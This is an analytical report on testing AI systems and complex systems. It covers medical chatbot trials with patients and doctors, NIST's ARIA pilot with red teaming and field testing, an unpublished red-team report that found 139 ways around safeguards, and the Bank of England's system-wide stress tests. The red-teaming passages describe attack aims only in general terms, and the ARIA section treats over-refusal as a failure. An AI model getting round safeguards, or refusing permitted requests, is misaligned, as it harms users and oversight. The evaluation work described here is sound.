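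The trial tested the chatbots under ordinary use, similar to the field testing that the US standards agency NIST treats as one of three levels of testing in its ARIA pilot. It was not red-teaming in the strict sense, because nobody was trying to make the chatbots fail, and it doesn't show what would happen if, say, someone invented symptoms to obtain a drug. A red team could still use its findings by deleting one important detail at a time from each scenario, starting with those that participants tended to omit, and recording whether the chatbot asks for it. That would test for the first loss but not the second, which depends on what people do with the answer.

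The most common objection is that the models are old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users will benefit. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP who was one of the trial's investigators replies that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain.

That reply is only partly convincing, because some of the prominent studies of newer systems tested them without users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that the tool, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports a study with nearly the opposite result, in which almost all models, including recent ones, tended to send people to a doctor unnecessarily.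 *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes some of the failures in such tests to the tests' format. These studies assess the models' medical judgement and cannot show whether people have become better at using the advice.

### Has the gap narrowed for doctors?

More trials have involved doctors, who should be better than the public at describing a case and judging an answer. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 50 doctors worked through difficult diagnoses. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for doctors without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The trial did not test why the doctors gained so little from GPT-4.

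More recent trials have found that AI helps. The 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes a randomised trial in which 101 American doctors planned treatment for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. The doctors did better with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but they still scored below leading models working alone. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the model and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all its suggestions to their own ideas, they would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4.

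This resembles the second loss in the Oxford trial, though the scoring may exaggerate it. The automated grader often counted an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it, which penalises doctors who write briefly. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from newer models. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes another trial by Goh and colleagues, in which the older GPT-4 had already raised 92 doctors' scores on managing patients by 6.5 percentage points, while adding about two minutes per case. AI may simply help more with planning care than with diagnosis.

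Doctors can also trust a model too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions, then showed them an AI assistant's answers with its sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

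The study also measured how doctors behave when the model is wrong, the kind of figure missing from the benefits agency's arithmetic. In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the assistant was wrong, and in 17 of them the doctor gave up the right answer. Doctors who thought a source supported the wrong answer switched to it in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The numbers are small, but they suggest that adding citations, which many people would consider a safety feature, can make some errors harder to catch.

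Doctors can also influence the model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that a model's advice can improve or worsen once a clinician shares a suspected diagnosis. A test that gives the model only the facts of the case would not detect this effect.

Together, the trials suggest that doctors now gain from AI help but usually still do worse than the best model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which two ways of working with AI both improved diagnosis but neither clearly beat the AI alone. The pattern extends beyond chatbots. *RareLens* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together were, on average, less accurate than the better of the two alone.

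*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports one exception. In that study, 68 students diagnosed three cases each. Those with GPT-4o got 77.5% right, compared with 32.4% for the others, and they also did better than GPT-4o alone. The Oxford trial also used GPT-4o, so people can benefit even from an old model. The students had medical training and a narrow task, and either could explain the difference from the Oxford result.

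### Newer evidence on the public

It is still unclear whether the gap has narrowed for the public. One promising approach is to have the chatbot conduct the interview, so that patients don't have to guess what matters. In a study at a Boston clinic, 98 real patients talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, although they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. It also could not test what people would do with only the chatbot's advice,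 because every patient was about to see a doctor.

Tools built to assess symptoms may help too. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study in which patients were less uncertain after using one and used health services more appropriately. Unlike the Oxford trial, the study followed the care that patients actually sought.

A closer counterpart to the Oxford trial took place in China in 2025. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, randomly assigned 6,360 people, nearly five times as many as at Oxford, to use either the DeepSeek chatbot or a search engine. The design also compares the chatbot's users with the chatbot alone, so the results could show whether the gap between the two persists with a newer model and a different public.

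## One application tested three ways: the NIST ARIA pilot

The Oxford trial compared chatbots working alone with chatbots in ordinary use. In the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried a design that also includes attackers. Five organisations submitted seven applications, all chatbots based on large language models. Each application faced a fixed set of prompts (model testing), people trying to break it (red teaming) and people using it normally (field testing). NIST published the official report, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in November 2025 (NIST, 2025).

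*The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters et al., 2024) explains why NIST wanted to test more than the model. After a model produces a bad output, someone has to see it, and they may or may not notice the error or act on it. If a chatbot puts peanuts in a recipe for a person with a nut allergy, the harm depends on whether that person reads the ingredients before cooking.

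### Three harmless tasks

The pilot used three everyday tasks as stand-ins for more serious risks. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) describes them as follows.

| Task | What the application should do | Example of a failure | Risk it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | It reveals a key plot detail | Leaks of private data, intellectual property or dangerous information |
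| Meal Planner | Fit food advice to a person's diet and allergies | It suggests a food the person is allergic to | AI that works worse for some groups of people |
| Pathfinder | Give factual travel advice | It states that a flight from Los Angeles to Sydney takes three hours | Falsehoods stated with confidence |

Each task had rules, or guardrails, about what the application could and could not release. Withholding permitted information also broke the rules, so a TV application would fail if it refused to name an actor's other shows, just as it would if it gave away an ending. A developer therefore could not get a good score with a chatbot that refused nearly everything.

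NIST would not run tests with real personal information, so it checked whether applications could hold back facts about fictional characters. The reasoning is that people use much the same methods to extract any secret. But applications may not protect all secrets equally well. Developers have put a lot of work into making models refuse dangerous requests and probably much less into guarding sitcom plots, so an application could leak a plot but still withhold dangerous information. The link between the test and the real risk is weaker still for the meal planner. Testers have to compare groups to find out whether an application serves some worse than others, and the published scores do not include that comparison.

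In model testing, a script sent the prompts. All eight prompts for the meal planner were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a vegetarian guest, a $50 budget, a nut allergy and a request for the food to be "the more raw, the better."

The red teamers were volunteers. Any adult living in the United States could sign up for the online exercise in September and October 2024, and 457 people did (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). NIST's instructions suggested, for example, getting the travel application to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers chose a show, meal or trip that interested them and chatted until they had what they needed. Under the plan, testers would not know which application they were using.

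### From a conversation to a score

Seven annotators made 1,582 judgements about 508 conversations from the pilot. They judged, among other things, whether the application had worked as its developer claimed, whether it had answered the request and whether it had broken a guardrail. In questionnaires, field testers rated how helpful, accurate and complete the information was, and red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked.

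NIST combines all this in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which runs from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) sets out the calculation as a tree, with individual answers at the bottom, each level above summarising the one below, and a single score at the top. The published examples measure only "validity and reliability," roughly whether the application does its job properly and consistently.

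For the meal planner's model test, annotators' answers to five questions gave scores of 9.00 for not working as claimed, 7.00 for not addressing the request, 5.33 for breaking guardrails, 4.24 for out-of-date information and 5.95 for likely user dissatisfaction. Their average is the model-testing score:

(9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95) ÷ 5 = 6.30

The field-testing score of 2.80 is the average of two branches, the mean of the annotators' answers (3.56) and the median of the testers' own ratings (2.03). The red-teaming score of 3.39 is calculated the same way, except that it uses the mean of the red teamers' answers instead of a median.

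| Risk score | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

In every row the overall score equals the worst of the three levels, because Greenberg and colleagues use the maximum at the top of the tree. This keeps a good result in one test from offsetting a bad result in another. An average would have given the meal planner 4.16. But using the maximum also means that the least reliable test can determine the overall score, and Greenberg and colleagues warn that the meal planner's high scores in model testing came from small samples.

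### Why the levels disagree

The travel and TV applications looked safest under fixed prompts, which fits what people who argue for system-level tests often expect, that model tests are too lenient. But the meal planner looked more than twice as risky under fixed prompts as it did with ordinary users.

Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the meal planner. Users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, the application may handle single automated prompts poorly, or the prompts may not resemble what people ask. If users had overlooked the problems, annotators reading the users' conversations should have found them, but the annotators gave those conversations only 3.56. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the conversations themselves.

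The script may be partly to blame. Several of the eight prompts sound like replies in a conversation, including a complaint about missing cheese that ends by asking whether the ingredients should include it. If the script sent each prompt separately, the application had no recipe to correct. A person would explain what they meant, but a script moves on to the next prompt. Here the user may have made the system work better, the opposite of what happened in the Oxford trial.

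The TV application's high field-testing score has a different cause. The application did worst with ordinary users mainly because they found it mediocre, not because it gave away more secrets. Field testers reported no spoilers, so that question scored 0.0, but they gave middling ratings for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, each of which was converted to a score of 5.00. Annotators scored field testing 3.26 for broken guardrails, lower than model testing (5.00) or red teaming (5.40).

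Even the order of the levels depends on whether the field testers' ratings are summarized by their median or their average. NIST used the median of the five ratings, which was 5.00. The average was 3.33, and using it would have lowered the field-testing score from 4.29 to 3.46, just below the red-teaming score.

The testers' 0.0 for spoilers is also hard to interpret. Some of the violations that annotators found may have involved withholding harmless information, which the questionnaire did not ask about. Testers may also have missed some spoilers, because someone who has never watched a series may not recognise a spoiler until they watch it. Similarly, asking a caseworker at the benefits agency whether anything went wrong won't reveal a forged payslip that the model has passed.

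The questions also differ between levels, so the scoring could explain part of the disagreement. Annotators answered five questions at every level, and averaging only those makes the comparison fairer. The meal planner then scores 6.30 in model testing, 3.41 in red teaming and 2.84 in field testing. The TV application scores 2.29, 3.74 and 2.88, and the travel application 0.72, 3.04 and 2.13. The fixed prompts in model testing still produce the best results for the TV and travel applications and the worst for the meal planner, but attackers now produce worse results than ordinary users for all three.

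If that pattern holds more widely, a developer cannot correct for a model test's weaknesses by adding a safety margin, because the error can go in either direction. Three applications are far too few to show how often each kind of error occurs.

### How much weight the scores can bear

The three examples draw on 196 annotated sessions, 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. NIST has not yet worked out margins of error for the scores. It also says that comparisons between applications are not meaningful, because each had a different task. The table therefore does not show that the meal planner is a worse product than the travel application.

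Annotators answered neither yes nor no in 334 of 964 judgements on whether an application had broken a guardrail. They found a violation in 29% of the remaining 630. NIST separately lists 267 calibrated judgements, and annotators found a violation in 18% of those. Calibration usually means getting annotators to apply the same standard. The two sets may cover different conversations, so calibration may not explain the whole difference, but the gap is a reason to be careful with scores based on individual judgements.

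The scores for low-value information look oddly similar across the three applications. They were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and all three were 4.69 in red teaming. Chatbots doing three unrelated jobs are unlikely to match so closely. Two annotators made only 65 judgements in this category across the whole pilot, and the scores probably reflect the scoring procedure more than the applications. These scores still count as much as any other item in the annotators' averages.

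Equal weighting also affects what the red-teaming score means. The red teamers' part of the score combines the number of successful attacks with how irrelevant the answers seemed. For the meal planner, these scored 1.89 and 4.20, so dull or rambling answers raised the score more than successful attacks did. NIST chose which questions would count toward the index only after testing had finished. In future, it plans to choose them at the design stage and to explore giving some questions more weight.

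### A chatbot and its user, without an institution

ARIA tests a larger system than a model-level evaluation does, but that system is one person and one chatbot, with no colleagues, managers, deadlines or older software. In an ARIA-style test at the benefits agency, testers could feed the model old claims, invite people to submit forgeries and watch caseworkers handle an ordinary queue. The test would not reveal that one payment server had missed an update, or that retraining on appeals was making the model more lenient. Schwartz and colleagues chose to begin with risks visible in conversations and left wider effects, such as those on the workforce, for later.

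The field test also stops before anyone acts. NIST asked testers how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, but the published scores exclude those answers, which in any case measure only intentions. The Oxford trial went slightly further by scoring the decisions people made, though its patients were pretending too. NIST presented ARIA from the start as research and "not for reporting, oversight or certification purposes," so a low score does not certify an application as safe.

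### The red-teaming report that NIST did not publish

In October 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence invited red teamers from among the online exercise's 30 highest scorers to a second event, held at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Kennedy and colleagues, who include organisers of the exercises, say that an unnamed US government partner helped to run the event. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes the event as part of ARIA and puts the number of participants at about 40.

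Over two days, with company representatives present, the red teamers attacked four systems: Meta's Llama model, the AI platform Anote, a video avatar generator from Synthesia and a security product from Robust Intelligence. These were more varied than the pilot's chatbots. The red teamers also had to judge whether NIST's own list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for red teaming.

The Decoder reports that the participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, and that some of NIST's risk categories were too vague to use. The count does not measure how serious the gaps were. The work did not require specialist technical skills, and in the blog post *Red Teaming 2*, a participant remarks that developers now have to worry about someone with a humanities doctorate breaking their model.

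The participants wrote a report that was never officially published, as the same blog confirms in *unofficial publication* (2025). People familiar with the matter told Wired that officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder. A former NIST employee said publishing such work had already been "very difficult" under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so the reason remains unconfirmed. The companies could presumably learn from what their representatives saw, but other organisations using NIST's list of risks had no official account of which categories had failed.

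The 2024 plan was for ARIA to involve hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers once it was fully running. NIST has continued to develop the method. On September 18, 2026, it issued the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. A month earlier, ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) had announced a draft of a broader four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own AI evaluations.

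## Stress-testing a financial system: the Bank of England's system-wide exercise

The ARIA pilot tested one chatbot with one user at a time, but financial regulators have experience with much larger systems. In 2023 and 2024, the Bank of England asked roughly 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes and investment funds what each would do in the same market crash, then checked whether their plans could all work at once. The exercise involved no AI models, but the method could suit any group of organisations that will need one another's help in an emergency.

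### Testing one bank at a time

In an ordinary bank stress test, the regulator gives every bank the same scenario, such as a deep recession. Each bank projects its losses and subtracts them from its capital, the owners' stake, which absorbs losses before lenders or depositors do. The regulator then compares the remaining capital with a minimum called the hurdle. Suppose a bank has £14 billion of capital and £100 billion of assets, after weighting each asset by its risk. If the recession costs it £6 billion, it has £8 billion left, or 8% of those assets, so it would pass a 7% hurdle.

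A reverse stress test starts from failure and works back to possible causes. The same bank would fall to its hurdle if it lost £7 billion, so its staff look for events that could cost that much, such as a property crash that coincides with a fraud at a large borrower. This can reveal dangers that nobody would have included in a standard scenario. The hazard analysis applied to Knight Capital starts from losses for much the same reason.

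Either test can miss how banks affect each other. The scenario usually fixes how far prices fall, so the result is the same whether one bank sells bonds to protect itself or every bank does. In a real crisis, those sales would push prices down further and cause losses at other banks, including some that had passed the test.

### How ten cautious funds can make a small loss bigger

Suppose ten funds each hold 100 worth of the same kind of asset. Each fund has 20 of its own money (its equity) and has borrowed the other 80. Each must keep its assets at five times its equity, and each unit sold lowers the asset's price by 0.02%.

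Prices now fall by 2%. Each fund's assets are worth 98, but it still owes 80, so its equity is down to 18. The rule allows it assets of only 5 × 18 = 90:

sale = 98 − (5 × 18) = 8

If only one fund sold 8 units, prices would fall by 8 × 0.02% = 0.16%. But all ten funds sell, and the combined 80 units lower prices by 1.6%. Each fund loses another 1.44 on its remaining 90 and has to sell 5.76 more to restore its ratio. Those sales lower prices by about 1.15%, and the process repeats.

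| Cause of the price fall | Price fall | Loss per fund | Next sale per fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original shock | 2.00% | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| First sales | 1.60% | 1.44 | 5.76 |
| Second sales | 1.15% | 0.95 | 3.82 |
| Third sales | 0.76% | 0.60 | 2.38 |

The falls keep shrinking, and those after the original shock eventually total about 4.6%. By then each fund has lost 5.8, nearly three times its loss from the shock itself. A test of one fund alone would have put the loss at about 2.2, even allowing for the effect of its own sales. The difference comes from second-round effects. It is an interaction failure because every fund obeyed a sensible limit on its debt, but together they made the slump worse.

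The outcome depends heavily on the figure of 0.02%. If each sale moved prices half as much, each fund would lose a total of 3.1 instead of 5.8. How much each sale moves prices depends on who is willing to buy while others are selling, which a fund cannot learn from its own accounts.

### What the Bank asked the firms to do

Britain went through a spiral like this in autumn 2022. Many pension schemes use liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to hold more gilts (UK government bonds) so that the schemes' assets rise and fall in value with the pensions they owe. When gilt prices dropped, LDI funds needed money quickly and sold gilts, which lowered prices further. LDI funds and pension schemes sold about £38 billion of gilts in three weeks, according to the Bank of England's final report on the exercise (2024).

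Central banks had already used computer models to study such spirals, but the models were poor at capturing how firms behave under pressure. Ordinary stress tests involved real firms but usually covered one type of firm at a time. The Bank wanted to combine the two approaches. It announced the exercise in June 2023 and began the first round of the scenario that November, according to the timeline in its *System-wide exploratory scenario*.

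In the scenario, a sudden geopolitical crisis hits markets for ten business days. The interest rate on gilts rises by 1.15 percentage points, and the extra interest investors demand on sterling corporate bonds rises by 1.3 points. A mid-sized hedge fund defaults, and government-owned investment funds announce they will hold less of rich countries' debt. The firms received daily figures for about 40 market prices and indicators, along with a written account of events that left them unsure what would come next.

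In the first round, funds, insurers and pension schemes worked out their losses day by day and explained what they would sell, borrow or keep. Banks reported which clients they would lend to and how many bonds they would buy. Firms also estimated how much they would owe each other in margin, the collateral that protects one party to a trade if the other defaults. The Bank of England added up the answers and looked for plans that contradicted one another.

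In the second round, the Bank told firms what it had found and gave them a worse scenario that reflected their combined actions. In this scenario, corporate bonds had fallen further, and borrowing and hedging had become harder. The firms could then revise their plans. The Bank also used this round to test other conditions, such as banks having to cut their lending to funds by 15%.

The sample was large enough for the Bank to draw some conclusions about whole markets. Participants accounted for over 60% of gilt trading in 2023 and over 90% of LDI funds that borrow. The participating banks did about 74% of banks' business in gilt repo, short-term lending in which a firm sells a gilt and agrees to buy it back later. The Bank scaled up the firms' answers to estimate the effect on each market, and spoke to about 20 other firms to help fill gaps.

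### Loans that funds expected and banks would refuse

The shock left funds, insurers and pension schemes owing about £94 billion in margin. They met most of this by handing over bonds, which was less disruptive than selling them. But some of their plans also relied on borrowing more through repo, and many banks did not intend to provide the extra lending.

More than half of the fund managers saw extra repo as a way to meet at least some urgent needs. Over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more. Banks were willing to renew existing repo for almost all participating clients but would have increased it for fewer than 20%.

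Most banks could have lent more during the scenario, in which several chose to borrow a total of £20 billion from the Bank of England. They were mainly worried that clients might default, especially after the hedge fund's collapse. Many also doubled their "haircuts", the gap between what a bond is worth and what a bank will lend against it. With a 2% haircut, a gilt worth £100 raises £98; doubling the haircut reduces that to £96.

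In this scenario the refusals did little damage, because funds asked for only small amounts and could use cash or other assets instead. The danger would be much greater if funds began with less cash. A fund that was unexpectedly refused a loan might sell bonds quickly, and an investor might be unable to borrow money to buy cheap gilts. When the Bank asked banks how they would cut their gilt repo lending by 15%, their answers implied that hedge funds would lose around 30% of their gilt repo borrowing.

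### A bond market with too few buyers

The gilt market held up. Funds and pension schemes sold about £4.7 billion of gilts, much less than in 2022, and banks and hedge funds bought most of them. One reason was that LDI funds now held much larger collateral reserves, as regulators had required after the 2022 crisis.

Those reserves moved some of the pressure elsewhere. LDI funds used them to meet the first margin calls, then asked pension schemes for about £16.5 billion to refill them within days. Many schemes had agreed in advance which assets to sell in response, often including corporate bonds. Some insurers also sold corporate bonds because they feared the bonds would be downgraded, and banks sold to reduce their risk.

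Banks normally buy bonds from clients who want to sell, then hold them until other buyers appear. In the first round, they were willing to take on only about £4 billion of sterling corporate bonds, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. They soon reached their limit, leaving about £3 billion of sell orders unfilled. Even after the Bank of England lowered bond prices further in the second round, about £2 billion of orders remained unfilled.

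The Bank calls this a "jump to illiquidity", when a market in which firms can normally sell suddenly has too few buyers near the current price. Other investors expected to buy, but over weeks or months. They would need time to study the companies that issued the bonds, and some would need loans that banks were unlikely to make. Investors also tend not to hold much cash in reserve for a crash, because it earns too little in ordinary years.

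The firms did not fall into a spiral, unlike the ten funds in the worked example. Lower bond prices forced some to sell more bonds to raise the same cash, but the Bank found no sign that this would create a large new need for cash. The market would probably recover after a period in which companies and investors could not rely on it.

### Why mismatched expectations were the main finding

The expected repo loans are the clearest example of something that tests of individual firms would miss. A fund can pass a thorough stress test while assuming that its bank will lend, and the bank can pass its own test while planning to refuse risky requests. Both plans are reasonable, but they are incompatible. The Bank of England could see this only because it asked both sides about the same event and compared their answers.

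The corporate bond finding has a similar cause. Any one pension scheme could have sold its bonds easily if few others were selling, but the schemes were in effect all counting on the same £4 billion of buying by banks.

A mismatch is also less sensitive to the details of the scenario than a price forecast. If the shock had been somewhat smaller, the Bank's estimate of unfilled sell orders would have changed, but many funds would probably still have expected loans that banks did not want to make. Firms can act on the finding without waiting for new rules, through steps such as arranging loans from several banks or keeping more cash. However, if many firms sell bonds earlier in a crisis in response, they may cause a different problem, and the Bank would need another exercise to find it.

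Some mismatches went in the safer direction. Clearing houses, which stand between the buyer and seller in many trades, collect "initial margin" to cover possible losses if a firm defaults. The median estimate by firms that deal directly with them was nine times the clearing houses' own projection. The firms assumed margin would jump as it had in earlier crises, but the clearing houses' models already included data from those crises and so barely reacted to another one. Relying on past experience in this way could also lead firms to underestimate margin after several calm years.

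The Bank used the repo results to support a new facility that would let it lend directly to pension schemes, insurers and LDI funds if the gilt market broke down. It also began to consider reforms to the repo market. It did not grade any firm, because the exercise had no pass mark.

### The second exercise: private markets

In December 2025 the Bank launched a second exercise, on private equity and private credit. Private equity funds buy companies, often with borrowed money, and private credit funds lend to companies directly. Companies owned by private equity employ more than two million people in Britain, according to the Bank. These markets have grown quickly, and regulators know much less about them than about banks. The asset managers taking part account for around a third of UK private equity buyouts and around half of private lending to companies.

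The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) describes the design. The 46 participants include banks, pension schemes and insurers, and 17 of them manage private equity or private credit funds, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *BoE weighs easing capital rules as stress test gathers pace* (2026). Participants again answer in two rounds, but the scenario lasts five years instead of ten days because losses on private companies take time to appear.

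In that scenario, which the Bank of England published in June 2026, trade breaks down, energy prices jump and a global recession follows. UK output falls by 4%, the Bank's interest rate reaches 7%, unemployment peaks at 7.5% and share prices fall by 35%. AI makes the downturn worse in two ways. Investors mark down software companies that they think AI will disrupt. Expensive energy and a hardware shortage also slow AI development, so AI does little to help the economy.

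The Bank is again looking for mismatched expectations, this time partly about what companies are worth. Private companies rarely change hands, so their owners and lenders have to estimate their value. An owner might value a company at £100 million and expect to refinance it, while the lender thinks it is worth £70 million and wants its money back. In a long recession, many such disagreements could surface at once as loans fall due.

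The first round was in its final stages in October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The Bank planned to release interim findings later in the year and a final report in early 2027, so it is too early to judge whether the method works as well for slow losses as for a sudden crash.

### Where the method is weak

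The first exercise covered one shock from one starting date, October 31, 2023. On that date, hedge funds were lending more in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. By the time the report came out 13 months later, they were borrowing around £50 billion more than they lent. The Bank estimated that the same shock in October 2024, along with a 10% cut in repo lending to hedge funds, could have led to as much as £5 billion of additional gilt sales. Additional sales of £5 billion would have more than doubled the total and used up all the banks' remaining willingness to buy. The reassuring result for gilts may therefore have been out of date when the report was published.

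The Bank partly made up for this by working backwards, much as in a reverse stress test. It calculated that about £0.5 billion of extra sales of long-dated gilts would have exhausted what banks were prepared to buy at the scenario's prices. Regulators can see from this how thin the margin was, whatever the cause of the extra sales.

In both scenarios, the institution in serious trouble is also outside the group taking part. It is a hedge fund in the first and a foreign life insurer in the second, so firms did not have to plan for the collapse of another participant, such as a bank on which many of them rely. The first exercise was also too short for banks to suffer large losses on their loans. The Bank found that banks under more pressure would probably have cut lending to more clients.

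The results record what firms said they would do, with time to think and no money at risk. The Bank acknowledged that bank executives might be more cautious in a real crisis, when they would face large sales in several markets at once. *Private credit firms draft in City advisers* (Lyon, 2026) reports that participants in the private-markets exercise may also hire outside advisers. Advisers may improve the calculations, but their answers could be more orderly than the decisions a fund's own managers would make under pressure.

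Some of the answers are more credible than others. A pension scheme that has already instructed its manager to sell certain bonds will probably sell them, and the managers said they had very little freedom to do otherwise. A bank's promise to buy £500 million of bonds in a panic is less credible. The corporate bond finding is probably one of the more reliable results, because it depends largely on those prior instructions and more cautious banks would buy even less.

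Two rounds may also be too few to reveal a spiral of selling. In the ten-fund example, the first two waves of selling cause only about three-fifths of the total further fall in prices. The Bank looked for signs of continued selling and found few, but it relied on the firms' own accounts of what they would do next.

The Bank cannot force private equity or investment funds to take part because it does not regulate them, according to PE Insights' *BoE targets resilience of $16tn private markets with first-ever sector-wide stress test*. Funds with something to hide can decline. The Bank also has to limit what it asks of firms to keep them willing to take part. The Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes* says the pace of the private-markets exercise has to take account of the cost to participants.

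Even in the first exercise, the sample leaned towards large firms. Most banks said that in a crisis they would prioritise their larger and preferred clients, so smaller funds could find it harder to borrow than the results suggest. On the other hand, firms may answer more honestly when the Bank isn't grading them and won't publish their individual results.

### Do stress tests predict real crises?

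Ordinary stress tests have missed some failures. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed a Europe-wide test in July 2011, but by October other institutions had become reluctant to lend to it and governments had to rescue it. The test had measured whether Dexia had enough capital, whereas its immediate problem was borrowing from other institutions. A system-wide exercise is designed to examine how institutions react to each other under stress, though it might not have predicted Dexia's collapse.

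The Bank's exercise has had one partial check. After war broke out in the Middle East in February 2026, energy prices rose sharply and gilt prices became volatile. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) concluded that hedge funds had made the moves in gilts larger by reducing their leveraged positions, but that repo markets kept working. It partly credited the reserves that LDI funds and money market funds had built up. In November the Bank reported that gilt and repo markets were still functioning well.

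This fits the 2024 report, which found the gilt market stronger than in 2022 and warned that hedge funds' growing debts could change that. But it is weak evidence that the method can predict events, because the war did not reproduce the scenario's shock, and working repo markets do not show whether banks would have refused the extra loans funds were counting on. The Bank had also described the exercise as hypothetical, not a forecast.

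It may never be clear whether the exercise's warning was right. If funds stop relying on repo because of the exercise, and the next crisis passes without a shortage of loans, the warning will look mistaken even though it worked. A better check would be to compare what each firm said it would do with what it did in the next period of stress. The Bank already has the stated responses of about 50 firms.

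### What an AI deployment could borrow

The two-round comparison of plans would also work well for the benefits agency. The agency could prepare for a sudden tripling of claims by separately asking four groups how they would respond: the company that supplies the AI model, the caseworkers' managers, the contractor that runs the payment system and the appeals office. The supplier might plan to limit use of the model and send the overflow to caseworkers. The managers might plan to save time by relying more on the model, and the appeals office might plan to borrow some of the caseworkers. These three plans could not all work on the same day, even though each could pass a review on its own.

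In the second round, the agency would show everyone the combined result, including any duplicate claims, and ask them to plan again. This would cost little and need no access to the model's code. The same approach could help several agencies that all expect emergency support from one supplier, just as the pension schemes all expected banks to buy their bonds. The Bank warned in its November report that common technologies and suppliers are already linking financial firms more closely.

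Adding up the damage would be much harder. Banks' losses and the capital that absorbs them are both measured in money, so a regulator can subtract the losses from the capital and compare the result with a hurdle. There is no agreed way to convert a wrongful refusal, a leaked medical record and a fraudulent payment into a common unit. Compensation can repay missing benefits but may not restore a home that someone lost while waiting for them. NIST's 0-to-10 risk score doesn't solve this, because it doesn't measure how much harm an organisation can absorb before it fails.

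Staff time could serve as a common unit for part of the problem. If caseworkers have 100 hours a day between them and spend six minutes on each claim, they can handle 1,000 claims a day. Three thousand claims would need 300 hours. The agency could add up the hours that each group's plan assumes and see the shortfall. Hours don't measure harm, so the agency would also need separate limits for that, such as a maximum number of eligible people who wait more than ten days and a maximum share of wrongful refusals. Meeting one limit would not make up for exceeding another.

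Financial markets also make second-round effects easier to trace. Much of the pressure passes between firms through prices, so the Bank could lower a price between rounds and ask firms to react. At the agency, pressure might spread through longer queues, caseworkers' growing trust in the model or the appeals that developers use to retrain it. Someone has to identify these routes first, through hazard analysis.

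Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include threats from advanced AI in a 2027 test of how financial firms cope with cyberattacks, a different kind of exercise from those on markets. According to Claims Journal, the Bank is also considering turmoil caused by AI as the subject of its next system-wide exercise, but has not decided. Officials worry, among other things, that AI trading agents could all react to a shock in the same way, like the ten funds. Testers could put copies of these agents in a simulated market and watch what they do, instead of relying on stated intentions.

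## AI traders in a simulated market: Project Logos and related experiments

Suppose 100 funds each let an AI agent manage their investments, and each agent sells heavily on one day in ten. If the agents decide independently, about ten funds sell on an average day, and 20 or more sell on only about one day in 500. But if the agents are all copies of one model and respond identically to the same news, all 100 funds sell on one day in ten and none sell on the other days. A test of a single agent would give the same result in both cases, because the agent sells on 10% of days in each.

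The agents don't have to be identical to cause trouble. Suppose that N funds each sell with probability p, and that ρ is the correlation between any two funds' decisions (0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match). The standard deviation, which measures how much the number of sellers varies from day to day, is:

standard deviation = √(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

For the 100 funds this is 3 when ρ is 0 and 30 when ρ is 1. A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice by comparing two funds, but it raises the figure to about 10. Heavy selling can also set off further sales, as in the ten-fund example.

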